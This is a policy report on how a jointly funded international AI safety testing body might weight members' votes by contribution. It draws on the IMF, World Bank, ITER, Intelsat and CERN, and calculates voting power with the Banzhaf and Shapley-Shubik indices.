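# Contribution-weighted voting in jointly funded frontier AI safety projects

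## What a shared AI safety body decides, and why votes might follow money

Contribution-weighted voting is a rule that gives each member of an organisation votes in proportion to what it pays or supplies. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use versions of it, and so does ITER, the seven-member project to build an experimental fusion reactor. If several governments, perhaps with companies and foundations, set up a joint organisation to test the most powerful AI models or find ways to make them safe, they would need a voting rule. Tying votes to money would probably give the members that paid most a larger say over which dangers the organisation studied. It is hard to tell from the contributions alone how much larger, because a member with nearly half the votes can have almost full control under one threshold for passing a decision and no advantage under another.

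### Testing, research and development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's can write, program, reason about science and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build most of them. Governments worry that these models could help people make weapons or break into computer networks, or could behave in ways nobody intended.

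A model evaluation starts with a question, such as whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Testers pick or build tasks that bear on the question, run the model on them, score the answers and interpret the scores. A model often does much better with more computing time, better instructions or access to software tools, so testers also have to try to draw out its full abilities, which they call capability elicitation. In 2024 specialists from the US, Britain and Singapore led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance across languages. One lesson, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, was how much small differences in method could change the scores.

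An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical organisation that does this work for a government. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists three jobs for these institutes: evaluating AI systems, researching how to assess their risks, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. The institutes have no direct regulatory power.

Evaluation needs skilled testers, computing power and access to other organizations' models. Safety research looks for methods, such as ways to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to interpret what happens inside it, and usually needs more computing power and deeper access. A development project trains its own frontier models, so its members would share something of large commercial and military value as well as research findings. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics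 laboratory, sometimes mean a development project and sometimes a research one. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, discussed a version that would do safety research instead of building its own systems, and noted that it would then depend on AI companies to learn about the most important models.

In this report, a shared body is a jointly funded organisation that evaluates frontier models, researches their safety, or does both. Its funders are the governments, companies and foundations that contribute to it. They can contribute computing time, staff or access to models as well as cash.

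### What the board would decide

The most important decision is probably how to split the budget between risks. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons requires biologists and secure facilities, while testing their hacking skill requires quite different people. Some members may care more about faked images, or about how models behave in their own languages. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises advice published by France's national AI evaluation institute for when money and time run short. The advice is to ask first what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A national institute can easily say whom its work is for, but this may be exactly what seven funders disagree about.

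Within the budget, the body also has to decide its research programme, meaning which projects to run. A budget line for cyber risk does not settle whether the staff test new models before release or spend three years on better methods. The board would also appoint a director, who would make many decisions that the board would never see.

Deciding what to publish is partly political. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for material such as test questions on chemical or biological hazards, which could help attackers or leak into the training data of later models. This is sensible but incomplete, because a government also has a reason to withhold a result when its own national champion has done badly. The board therefore has to decide who may hold a result back.

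Finally, the body decides whom to admit. A new member brings money, and perhaps models or expertise, but it also gains votes and has its own concerns. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists whether to admit China or AI companies among its open questions.

### How governments cooperate now

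The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest existing thing to a shared AI safety body, though the resemblance is limited. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They gave it its current name in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) announced. The US had been the first chair. AISI listed the same ten members in July 2026.

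The launch came with "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, audio and text, in separate pledges rather than a common fund. The US offered $3.8 million through its aid agency, Australia about $1.4 million a year through its science agency, and South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years through its own safety institute. The Knight Foundation pledged $3 million, the AI Safety Fund (backed by leading AI developers and philanthropies) $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000. These add up to about $11.3 million, counting a single year of the Korean money. Members had agreed on a joint research agenda, but each funder controlled its own money, so nobody needed a vote on how to spend it.

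NIST announced no voting rule at the network's launch and left governance and structure for the members to discuss. In practice, the members seem to talk until they agree. After the San Diego meeting of December 2025, NIST (2026) described a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations that reflected many of the existing efforts at CAISI, the American member institute, and added that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests". The network's first best-practice document, finished around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, builds most notably on a NIST publication. A member that arrives with staff and a finished text can evidently shape the outcome without any votes, though the American draft may simply have been the best one available.

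Consensus works fairly well for guidance, because a member that dislikes a paragraph on benchmarks can ignore it. It is harder to use for a joint budget, because members have already handed over their money and can't ignore a spending decision they dislike.

China isn't in the network. It has set up its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, with 29 participating countries, according to *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week. India has joined neither. The founders of a shared body would therefore be choosing between camps, or trying to bridge them, before they decided how to allocate votes.

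### Control before payment

A hypothetical body with seven members and a budget of $110 million a year illustrates the conflict over votes. One funder pays $50 million and the other six pay $10 million each. If every $10 million carries one vote, the large funder has five of the eleven votes (45.5%) and each small funder has one (9.1%). ITER's proportions are almost the same, with 45.6% for the EU and 9.1% for each of the other six members, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. Its author calls it a rough note that took about 20 hours and leaned heavily on conversations with language models, so it is more useful for orientation than as an authoritative source.

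Suppose the founders give each of the seven members one vote, so that four members make a majority. Four small funders, who together pay $40 million or 36% of the budget, can then decide how to spend all $110 million, even if the member that put in $50 million objects. If the founders instead give one vote per $10 million contributed, a majority is six votes out of eleven. The large funder then needs only one partner to settle the budget over the objections of the other five members, who have also put in $50 million between them.

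Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, distinguish decision costs from exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to pass anything, and one can also count the good proposals that fail along the way. Exploitation costs fall on members that lose a vote and have to live with the result. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Posner and Sykes point out that a higher threshold raises decision costs, because more states have to agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because a majority can override fewer of them. Under unanimity, no majority could override anyone in the seven-member body, and any $10 million funder could hold up the whole budget until it got its way.

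Unlike moving the threshold, weighting the votes shifts much of the risk of exploitation from the member paying $50 million to the members paying $10 million. This is why large and small payers tend to disagree about whether to weight votes at all, and not only about what percentage a decision should need. Posner and Sykes regard all the existing systems as unsatisfactory, and blame the difficulty of the design problem more than great-power politics. They propose quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue costs a member more than the last, but concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon.

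Part of the argument for giving large payers more votes is that they can weaken the group if they don't get their way. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, observe that large states with too few votes may reduce their participation or work behind the scenes to undo the group's decisions. The US Congress made the threat explicit in 1985 by passing the Kassebaum Amendment, which tied part of the American contribution to the United Nations to weighted voting on the budget.

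Small payers have reason to worry too. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, argues that when financial contributions buy voting power, large economies can also steer an organisation's resources towards partners they prefer. A small state might still join because it can leave later. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that treaties contain exit clauses more often where members decide by weighted or majority vote than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states against later changes of policy. A small state might also accept weighted voting because the body might not be worth joining without its largest funder, which provides 45% of the budget in the invented example.

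### How common weighted votes are

Most international organisations do not weight votes. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% used unanimity and 20% used weighted voting. New organisations with weighted voting became noticeably rarer after the late 1970s.

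Whether an organisation is among the fifth that weight votes tends to depend on what it does. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or fund raised the predicted probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and regulating a commodity raised it by 30. Having a major power among the founders raised it by only eight. They argue that a bank is useless without its big depositors, and a commodity agreement without its big producers, so those states can credibly threaten to stay away. Security organisations tend to require unanimity, because states want to be able to block decisions that affect their core interests.

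A shared AI safety body would resemble a bank in needing a few members with a lot of money, computing power or access to models. It would also resemble a security organisation whenever it tested whether a model could help with weapons, or found a flaw in a model that a member's army was using. Forethought tentatively thinks Western allies would accept weighted voting, since most of the opposition to it has come from developing countries, but allows that states may accept it only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in substantial sums. I expect a body that mostly buys computing and staff time to look more like a bank, and one that handles secret test results to look more like a security organisation.

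### The Seabed Authority and the United States

According to Forethought, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, "failed to get the US on board without weighted voting". The history is more complicated than this explanation suggests, but if it were right, founders of a shared AI body would have a strong reason to give large contributors the votes they ask for.

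The Authority comes from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States objected to the Authority's decision-making rules, but also to the mandatory transfer of mining technology and to limits on production. Negotiators rewrote this part of the treaty in 1994. They kept one vote per country and divided the Authority's governing Council into chambers of states with similar interests. *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*, from UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments for and against American membership, says the Nixon administration had advocated this approach in 1970. One chamber has a seat reserved for the United States if it ratifies the treaty. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so in a chamber of four the United States would need two allies to block one. Decisions on sharing mining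 proceeds require consensus, so the United States would be able to veto them.

Supporters of ratification regard this as enough. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* presents the new voting rules as the answer to one of several American objections that the negotiators met. The president urged Congress to approve the treaty in December 2004, but it was still before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 2006 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The United States remains an observer without a vote (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

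In UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS*, opponents object largely to a UN bureaucracy, the redistribution of wealth, and tribunals that might demand sensitive data. More votes might have eased the worry about redistribution but would have done little about the tribunals. Voting was one of the original objections, but it doesn't explain well why the United States is still outside the treaty.

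When American negotiators designed the International Trade Organization in the 1940s, they initially preferred equal voting. They proposed weighted votes like the IMF's when the talks went against them, then returned to equal voting once the draft charter contained what they wanted. A large funder of an AI body might likewise care less about its share of the votes if the founding agreement already reserved half the budget for the risks it cared about.

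### From contribution to priority

The worry that money would decide which AI risks get studied depends on four steps, and it can fail at any of them. First, a funder makes a contribution. Second, the rules turn the contribution into votes, which is simple for cash but much harder for computing time or access to a model, where someone has to set a price. Third, the votes give the funder power to change the outcome. Five votes out of eleven give a funder far more power when six can pass a budget than when all eleven must agree. Fourth, the funder uses that power to change which risks get studied.

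Voting power affects spending priorities only when the funders disagree about them. Suppose the large funder wants to spend $60 million of the $110 million on cyber risks and the other six want to spend $20 million. The amount spent then depends heavily on who can pass a budget. If all seven want to spend $40 million, the budget is the same however the votes are divided.

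## How contributions become votes

Founders who agree that votes should follow contributions can still disagree widely about how many votes each member should get, because contributions can be measured in different ways. One vote for every $10 million is a simple rule for a body funded entirely in cash for a single year, but members of existing organisations contribute in different years, in different currencies, or in kind, for example by supplying superconducting magnets. The IMF gives votes mainly for a quota based loosely on the size of a member's economy. The World Bank gives them for shares and grants, and ITER for components at values its members agreed in advance. Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite communications network, gave them for use of the satellites.

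### The IMF

Each IMF member has a quota, the amount it has to pay in. It can pay up to a quarter in widely accepted currencies or in SDRs, the IMF's own reserve asset, and pays the rest in its own currency. The member also gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, according to *What are quotas?*, an old explainer on the Fund. A bigger quota brings more votes and usually more access to loans, so governments often complain that their own quotas are too small. A shared AI body would have less to offer in return for contributions, because any government can read a published evaluation without helping to pay for it.

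To calculate what a country's quota should be, the IMF uses a formula that members agreed in 2008:

$$\text{calculated share} \propto (0.50\,\text{GDP} + 0.30\,\text{openness} + 0.15\,\text{variability} + 0.05\,\text{reserves})^{0.95}$$

Forethought defines the four variables, each measured as the country's share of the world total. GDP is weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers. Variability is how much its current receipts and net capital flows fluctuate, a rough sign of how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold.

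A hypothetical country with 10% of world GDP, 6% of openness, 4% of variability and 2% of reserves would score 5 + 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.1, or 7.5%. The exponent of 0.95, which the IMF calls a compression factor, then narrows the differences between countries. If one country's score is 200 times another's, its calculated share is about 153 times as large. Finally, the IMF rescales the results to add up to 100%.

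An IMF member receives one vote for each SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus basic votes, which every member receives in equal number. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, as Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. Its quota provides 3,007 of those votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. Basic votes make up almost a third of Ethiopia's total, so the country has 0.09% of all votes with 0.06% of all quotas.

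Each IMF member used to get a fixed 250 basic votes, which with today's quotas would amount to only about 1% of all votes. The IMF now sets basic votes at 5.502% of the total and divides them equally among members, so they grow whenever quotas do. They make little difference to the biggest members, as the table shows. In the seven-member AI body, the same rule would reduce the large funder's share of the votes from 45.5% to 43.7%.

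| Member | Share of IMF quotas | Share of IMF votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| China | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Germany | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Ethiopia | 0.06% | 0.09% |

These quotas differ from what the formula would produce because members treat it as a starting point for bargaining, and each new round builds on the quotas they already have. China's calculated share is roughly twice its actual share, while the US calculated share is a few points below its actual 17.4%. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists Belgium at 1.35% and Indonesia at 0.98%, although Indonesia's economy is about twice the size of Belgium's. Some of that gap comes from the formula's weight on openness, which favours small trading countries, and some from quotas carried over from earlier bargains.

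### The World Bank

The World Bank consists of several organisations with separate voting systems. Its oldest arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends to middle-income countries. Members get one vote for each share they hold in its capital, and basic votes add roughly another 5%. The International Development Association (IDA) makes grants and interest-free loans to the poorest countries. Most of its votes depend on how much members have given in its fundraising rounds, called replenishments, which donors normally hold every three years. In recent years the United States has had around 16% of the votes at the IBRD and around 10% at IDA.

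An IBRD member keeps its shares, and the votes attached to them, without paying again, even if it bought them decades ago. Forethought quotes a critic who thinks this made sense when the Bank was new and shares matched contributions fairly closely. The critic says some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence "out of proportion to their current costs". At IDA, a donor has to keep giving to hold its position, though its earlier gifts still count.

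The seven-member AI body's running costs would be more like IDA's than the IBRD's. The IBRD earns money on its loans and doesn't need new capital every year, while a testing organisation spends its income on salaries and computing and needs the same amount again the next year. If founding contributions carried permanent votes, later contributors would wonder what they were getting for their money.

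### ITER

ITER comes closest to the eleven-vote example. Under Article 6(10) of its treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), members' votes "shall reflect their contributions". The members left the number of votes each gets to the Council's rules of procedure. They use weighted votes only on certain matters, and only when they have failed to reach consensus.

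Europe pays five-elevenths of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members (China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) pay one-eleventh each. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share is due to fall from about 45% to 34%. The United States and Japan will then pay 13% each and the other four 10% each, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). If votes are proportional to contributions, Europe will lose about a quarter of its vote share because the project has entered a new phase. A shared AI body could plan for the same kind of change, for example if one funder pays for a secure testing centre and all the members then split the running costs.

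Most of what the members owe is hardware. Under Article 8 of the treaty, components, equipment, materials, services and seconded staff count as contributions in kind, at values set out in a separate document. In the original 2001 estimate, Europe's share was about €2.7 billion in 2008 prices, with about €1.7 billion for components and €1 billion in cash. Each member promised to deliver its components whatever they eventually cost.

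By December 2015, Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's part of ITER, estimated its overruns on in-kind contributions at more than €2 billion. The European Commission puts much of the blame on constant design changes by the central ITER Organization, which didn't have to pay for them because the members' agencies did. The reactor building was a particularly bad case because changes to the machine inside kept altering the building's specifications, and safety requirements tightened after the Fukushima accident.

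None of this increased Europe's agreed share. That looks unfair, but basing votes on actual spending would probably be worse. A member could gain influence by letting its contractors run over budget, and an efficient member would lose it. Fixed credits give each member a reason to build cheaply, but they gave the central staff no reason to leave the designs alone. In 2015 ITER set up a reserve fund to compensate the agencies for design changes that the central organisation had initiated. All members pay into the fund in proportion to their construction shares, so Europe pays 45% of any compensation it receives.

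Unlike cash, a contribution in kind can also be spent at home. Between 2008 and 2015, European companies and laboratories received about €3.6 billion in contracts for ITER work. A finance ministry can defend buying a magnet from a domestic factory more easily than transferring money to an international account. The same would be true of computing time from a domestic cloud company, so large funders of an AI body would probably press to contribute in kind.

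### Intelsat and CERN

Intelsat's founders tied both votes and investment to members' use of the system. In 1964 there was no satellite traffic to measure, so they estimated use from international telephone calls and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that including the domestic calls added calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico to the American total. The choice of which calls to count therefore favoured the largest member, even though the measure seemed neutral.

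Forethought puts the initial American share of the votes at 60.1%. New members could together receive no more than 17% of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, and this limit was supposed to keep the United States at 50.5% or above. But a 17% reduction would have taken 60.1% down to 49.9%, short of a majority. The initial share was probably 61%, which the same reduction would have taken to 50.6%.

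The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40% however much the country used the satellites. As other countries' traffic grew, the share kept falling, and by the late 1990s, shortly before Intelsat became a private company, it was about a fifth. Members did not have to negotiate the decline because they recalculated the shares from traffic, and those whose use had grown took over part of the others' investment.

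Use is harder to measure reliably at a testing body than it was at Intelsat. The obvious counterpart to Intelsat's telephone traffic is the number of evaluations a member requests, or the staff hours those evaluations take. A member could then gain votes by requesting evaluations that nobody needed. Intelsat had some protection against this because its members paid for the capacity they used.

CERN gives each member state one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and Slovakia a small fraction of that. Most decisions need a simple majority, although the Council aims for near-unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

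Large payers may accept this at CERN partly because its members want much the same thing, a better particle accelerator than any of them could afford alone. Scientists also advise the Council on which experiments deserve support, and it appoints them without regard to nationality, so governments have less to fight over. The funders of an AI body would probably not agree so easily on what they were paying for.

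### Promises and late payments

A jointly funded body can grant votes when members pledge money or when they pay it. The IBRD deliberately bases votes on subscribed capital, although members have paid in less than a tenth of it. The Bank can call for the rest if it cannot meet its debts, but has never had to. The unpaid capital is still useful because investors lend to the Bank on the strength of it. A shared AI safety project could not pay its testers with callable capital, so it would have little reason to give votes for it.

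Governments also make promises in good faith that their legislatures then don't approve. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota. Countries with nearly 93% of the votes backed it, and the decision largely followed a plan that the United States supported, as Shalal reported for Reuters. But no quota rises until members with 85% of quotas have formally consented, and many of them need new laws to do so. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, but the United States had not. The other 58 members that had not consented held less than 10% between them, so the increase could not take effect without the United States.

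In April 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). The IMF extended the deadline again, to 15 November. In mid-October, almost three years after the vote, the US Treasury was still working to get the approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), a news report on a statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The IMF could wait because it had enough money to keep lending, but a new testing body that had hired staff in reliance on a pledge could not wait nearly as long.

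Overdue contributions, or arrears, raise the same question once the body is running. Under the best-known rule, in the UN Charter, a country loses its General Assembly vote when it owes at least as much as it was due to pay for the previous two full years. If the seven-member body used this rule, the large funder could fall almost $100 million behind, nearly a full year's budget for the body, and keep all five votes.

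A stricter rule would count only money received. Suppose the large funder withholds $25 million because it dislikes the research programme. The body has then received $85 million, and the funder's share of the votes drops from 45.5% to 29.4%. This weakens withholding as a threat, since the funder loses votes just when it most wants to use them. It might also convince the funder that staying is no longer worthwhile. Some funders pay late only because their parliament has not yet passed a budget, so the rule would need a grace period of perhaps six months or a year.

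### Weights that fall behind

The IMF has to review quotas at least every five years, but a review doesn't have to change any member's share. The increase agreed in 2023 would raise every member's quota by 50%, so if it takes effect, China will still have 6.4% of quotas and the United States 17.4%.

Talks about changing the shares have moved slowly. Members had committed to developing possible approaches by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, pointed out that members then postponed this to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The IMF (2026) published the principles in April 2026, and they are meant to guide the next review, the seventeenth. Members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still works and have agreed to develop a new one. Under the principles, shares should better reflect countries' positions in the world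 economy, but no single review should change any member's share too much, and the poorest members should keep theirs.

Bessent's October statement supported a new formula and a realignment based on countries' relative positions in the world economy. This is a smaller concession than it may seem, because governments can agree on that phrase and still disagree about every weight in the formula. Even with a new formula, doubling China's share without "excessive change" in any one review would probably take two or three reviews, which means ten years or more.

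The World Bank reviews its shareholdings every five years, and a review was due in 2025. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, again called for emerging economies to have a stronger voice at the IMF and the World Bank. They cited these economies' growing share of world output, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026).

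At both institutions, the members that would lose votes help decide whether to reallocate them. Intelsat avoided this problem by agreeing on a calculation in advance and repeating it. A shared AI body could do the same, but it would have to decide how much of each member's past contributions to count. Suppose the seven members pay their original amounts for five years, and then the large funder cuts its contribution from $50 million to $10 million. Its vote share would depend heavily on how much its earlier payments still counted.

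| Votes follow | Before the cut | First year of the cut | Fifth year of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's payments | 45.5% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| The last three years' payments | 45.5% | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| All payments since the founding | 45.5% | 41.9% | 33.3% |

Counting all contributions since the founding rewards loyalty and protects a member that has one bad year, but it makes the body unattractive to newcomers. If an eighth member joined in the sixth year and paid $50 million, with the original seven paying as before, it would get 7% of the votes under the cumulative rule and 31% if only the current year counted. AI capabilities and the countries that have them can change a lot in five years, so the cumulative rule seems a poor choice. A three-year average would change slowly enough for staff to plan around and still let a newcomer catch up.

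### The price of a chip-hour

Computing time is probably the in-kind contribution that an AI body would want most. It is usually measured in chip-hours, each being one hour's use of one specialised AI processor. Suppose the large funder gives $20 million in cash and 10 million chip-hours a year, and the other six still give $10 million each in cash. The large funder's contribution is worth $50 million only if a chip-hour is worth $3. The prices below are invented, but the effect on votes follows arithmetically from them.

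| Price per chip-hour | Value of the large funder's contribution | Large funder's vote share | Each small funder's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $30 million | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| $2 | $40 million | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| $3 | $50 million | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| $4 | $60 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| $6 | $80 million | 57.1% | 7.1% |

At any price above $4, the large funder has a majority by itself. The cash and the chips are the same in every row, so whoever sets the price has considerable influence over who runs the body.

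Contributed computing time can be priced in several defensible ways. A company that owns its chips could count only electricity, maintenance and wear, which would give a low figure. It could also use the price it charges large customers on long contracts, or the higher price it advertises for hours bought at short notice. The funder will naturally prefer the advertised price, and the other six funders will prefer the low figure. A fairer price is what the body would have had to pay someone else for the same hours. The staff could ask other suppliers for bids and credit the funder with the lowest.

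The founders must also decide when to set the price. ITER fixed the value of its components at the start. This works fairly well for a magnet, because ITER needs that particular magnet however long it takes to make, but computing gets cheaper as new chips arrive. If the founders fix the price at $3 an hour for five years and the market price falls to $1, the large funder keeps 45.5% of the votes even though the body could by then buy the same hours for $10 million. Annual repricing would reduce the funder's share to 33.3%, but the funder could reasonably answer that it had paid for the chips when they were expensive. The founders could instead define the contribution as a sum of money and let the funder supply as many hours each year as that sum would buy.

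Votes could also depend on how much the chips are used. If the staff need only 4 million of the 10 million hours, crediting only the hours used, at $3 each, would give the funder 34.8% of the votes. But a reserve of idle chips has some value to a body that may have to test a new model at a few days' notice. The director would also change members' votes whenever the staff's work moved from one funder's data centre to another's. Members could avoid most of these problems by agreeing each year on how many hours the body needs and giving no credit beyond that.

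### Staff and access to models

Staff are somewhat easier to value. ITER counts staff lent by its members as contributions in kind. The simplest way to value them is by salary, but salaries for AI researchers vary enormously. Suppose a company lends ten researchers who earn $1 million each, and a government lends ten who do the same work for $150,000 each. At one vote per $10 million, the company gets one vote and the government gets 0.15.

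Crediting every secondee at the body's own pay scale would treat secondees from different members alike. It measures what the body saves by not hiring someone itself, which is what the other members gain. But a company would get little credit for sending its best people, and may send less capable staff instead. Some specialists are nearly impossible to hire at a public salary, so the founders might allow a higher rate for a short list of posts, though they would then have to negotiate which posts to include.

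Access to models is much harder to value. A model already on sale has a published price, so a company that gives testers free usage that would normally cost $2 million has arguably contributed $2 million. But hardly anyone sells the kinds of access that testers most want, such as examining a model before release, using a version without its safety training, or studying its internal workings. A company that offers such access can't easily show what it is worth.

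The two usual ways of valuing the company's contribution give such different results that they are little help in settling an argument between funders. One uses the cost to the company, which is mainly some engineers' time and extra security, perhaps a few million dollars. The other uses what the body would have to spend to do without the company, which is the cost of training a comparable model. If the other members paid $110 million in cash and a comparable model cost $1 billion to train, the first method would give the company almost no votes and the second would give it 90% of them.

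Intelsat's founders faced a similar problem. The United States was well ahead in satellite technology, and COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed. The founders based votes on telephone traffic rather than trying to value the American lead, and this happened to give the Americans a majority anyway.

An AI body should probably give no votes for access to models, and instead make access a condition of membership for companies or the subject of a separate contract. Otherwise a company would earn votes by letting the body test the company's products. But a company with no votes to gain might not provide access without another reason, such as a law that requires testing or customers who won't buy an untested model.

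## From vote shares to the power to decide

The number of votes a contribution earns doesn't by itself determine its voting power, which is how often those votes decide the outcome. From 1958 to 1972 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, had six members and took some decisions by weighted vote. France, Italy and West Germany had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other five cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each had an even number of votes. Leech and Leech point out in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions* that Luxembourg therefore had 6% of the votes but no voting power.

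In the eleven-vote example, by contrast, the large funder has only 45.5% of the votes but decides almost everything under a simple majority.

### Counting swings

Take any group of members that support a proposal, which game theorists call a coalition, and add one more member. If the proposal fails without that member and passes with it, the member has a swing. In symbols, member $i$ has a swing with coalition $S$ when

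$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j < q \le w_i + \sum_{j \in S} w_j$$

where $w$ is a member's number of votes and $q$ is the threshold in votes.

In the eleven-vote example, one funder has five votes, six funders have one each, and a simple majority is six. The six small funders can vote for or against a proposal in $2^6 = 64$ ways. If none of them supports it, the large funder's five votes aren't enough to pass it. If all six support it, it passes without the large funder's votes. In the other 62 cases the large funder decides the outcome, so it has 62 swings.

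A small funder has a swing only when the others have cast exactly five votes in favour. This happens when the large funder is the only other supporter, or when the other five small funders support the proposal and the large one doesn't. Each small funder therefore has two swings.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, is a member's share of all the swings. If $\eta_i$ is the number of swings that member $i$ has, then

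$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

There are 62 + (6 × 2) = 74 swings in total. The large funder has 62 of them, or 83.8%, and each small funder has 2, or 2.7%. Dividing a member's swings by $2^{n-1}$, the number of ways the other members can vote, gives the chance that the member is decisive if each other member votes by tossing a coin. For the large funder, this is 62/64, or 97%.

The Shapley-Shubik index, published in 1954, takes account of the order in which support builds up. Line the members up at random and add their votes one at a time. The pivotal member is the one whose votes take the total to the threshold, and the index is the share of all possible orders in which a member is pivotal:

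$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum covers all of member $i$'s swings, $s$ is the number of members in each coalition $S$, and $n$ is the total number of members. The large funder is equally likely to be in any of the seven places in the line. It is pivotal in the second through sixth places, so its index is 5/7, or 71.4%. The six small funders split the rest equally, at 4.8% each.

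The two indices differ by 12 percentage points for the same member, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, prefers Banzhaf, partly because Shapley-Shubik results clashed with independent evidence in an earlier comparison using company shareholders. Leech also cites Felsenthal and Machover, who distinguish influence over an outcome that everyone shares from competition for a prize that the winners divide, and who think the Shapley-Shubik index is unsuitable for measuring influence. A shared AI body would probably face both kinds of decision, since all its members can use a published evaluation but only some can win the contract to build a testing centre.

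### Raising the threshold

The large funder's power depends heavily on the threshold, even though its five votes never change.

| Votes needed | Banzhaf, large funder | Banzhaf, each small funder | Shapley-Shubik, large funder | Coalitions that can pass a proposal (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (simple majority) | 83.8% | 2.7% | 71.4% | 64 |
| 7 (60%) | 65.5% | 5.7% | 71.4% | 57 |
| 8 (two-thirds) | 41.2% | 9.8% | 57.1% | 42 |
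| 9 (three-quarters) | 26.8% | 12.2% | 42.9% | 22 |
| 10 (85%) | 18.9% | 13.5% | 28.6% | 7 |
| 11 (unanimity) | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 1 |

The two-thirds row is calculated the same way as the simple majority row. The large funder has a swing whenever three or more small funders support a proposal, which happens in 20 + 15 + 6 + 1 = 42 ways. A small funder has a swing only when the others have cast exactly seven votes. This happens when the large funder and two of the other five small funders support the proposal, and there are 10 such pairs. The total is 42 + (6 × 10) = 102 swings, and the large funder has 42 of them, or 41.2%.

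The large funder's Banzhaf share has halved, but it now has a veto, which it lacked under a simple majority. The six small funders have only six votes between them, so at any threshold of seven or more they can't pass anything without the large funder. Raising the threshold from a simple majority to 60% would therefore take away their only way of outvoting it, even though the proposal might look like a concession to them.

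Both indices miss this because they combine the power to stop decisions with the power to get them through. The sociologist James Coleman separated the two in 1971. He also proposed a measure of how easily the whole body can act:

$$A = \frac{\omega}{2^n}$$

Here $\omega$ is the number of coalitions with enough votes to pass a proposal, and $2^n$ is the number of possible coalitions, including the empty one. In the eleven-vote example, $A$ is 50% under a simple majority and 33% under a two-thirds majority. At an 85% threshold, only seven of the 128 coalitions can pass a proposal: the full membership and the six groups that leave out one small funder. $A$ is then 5.5%.

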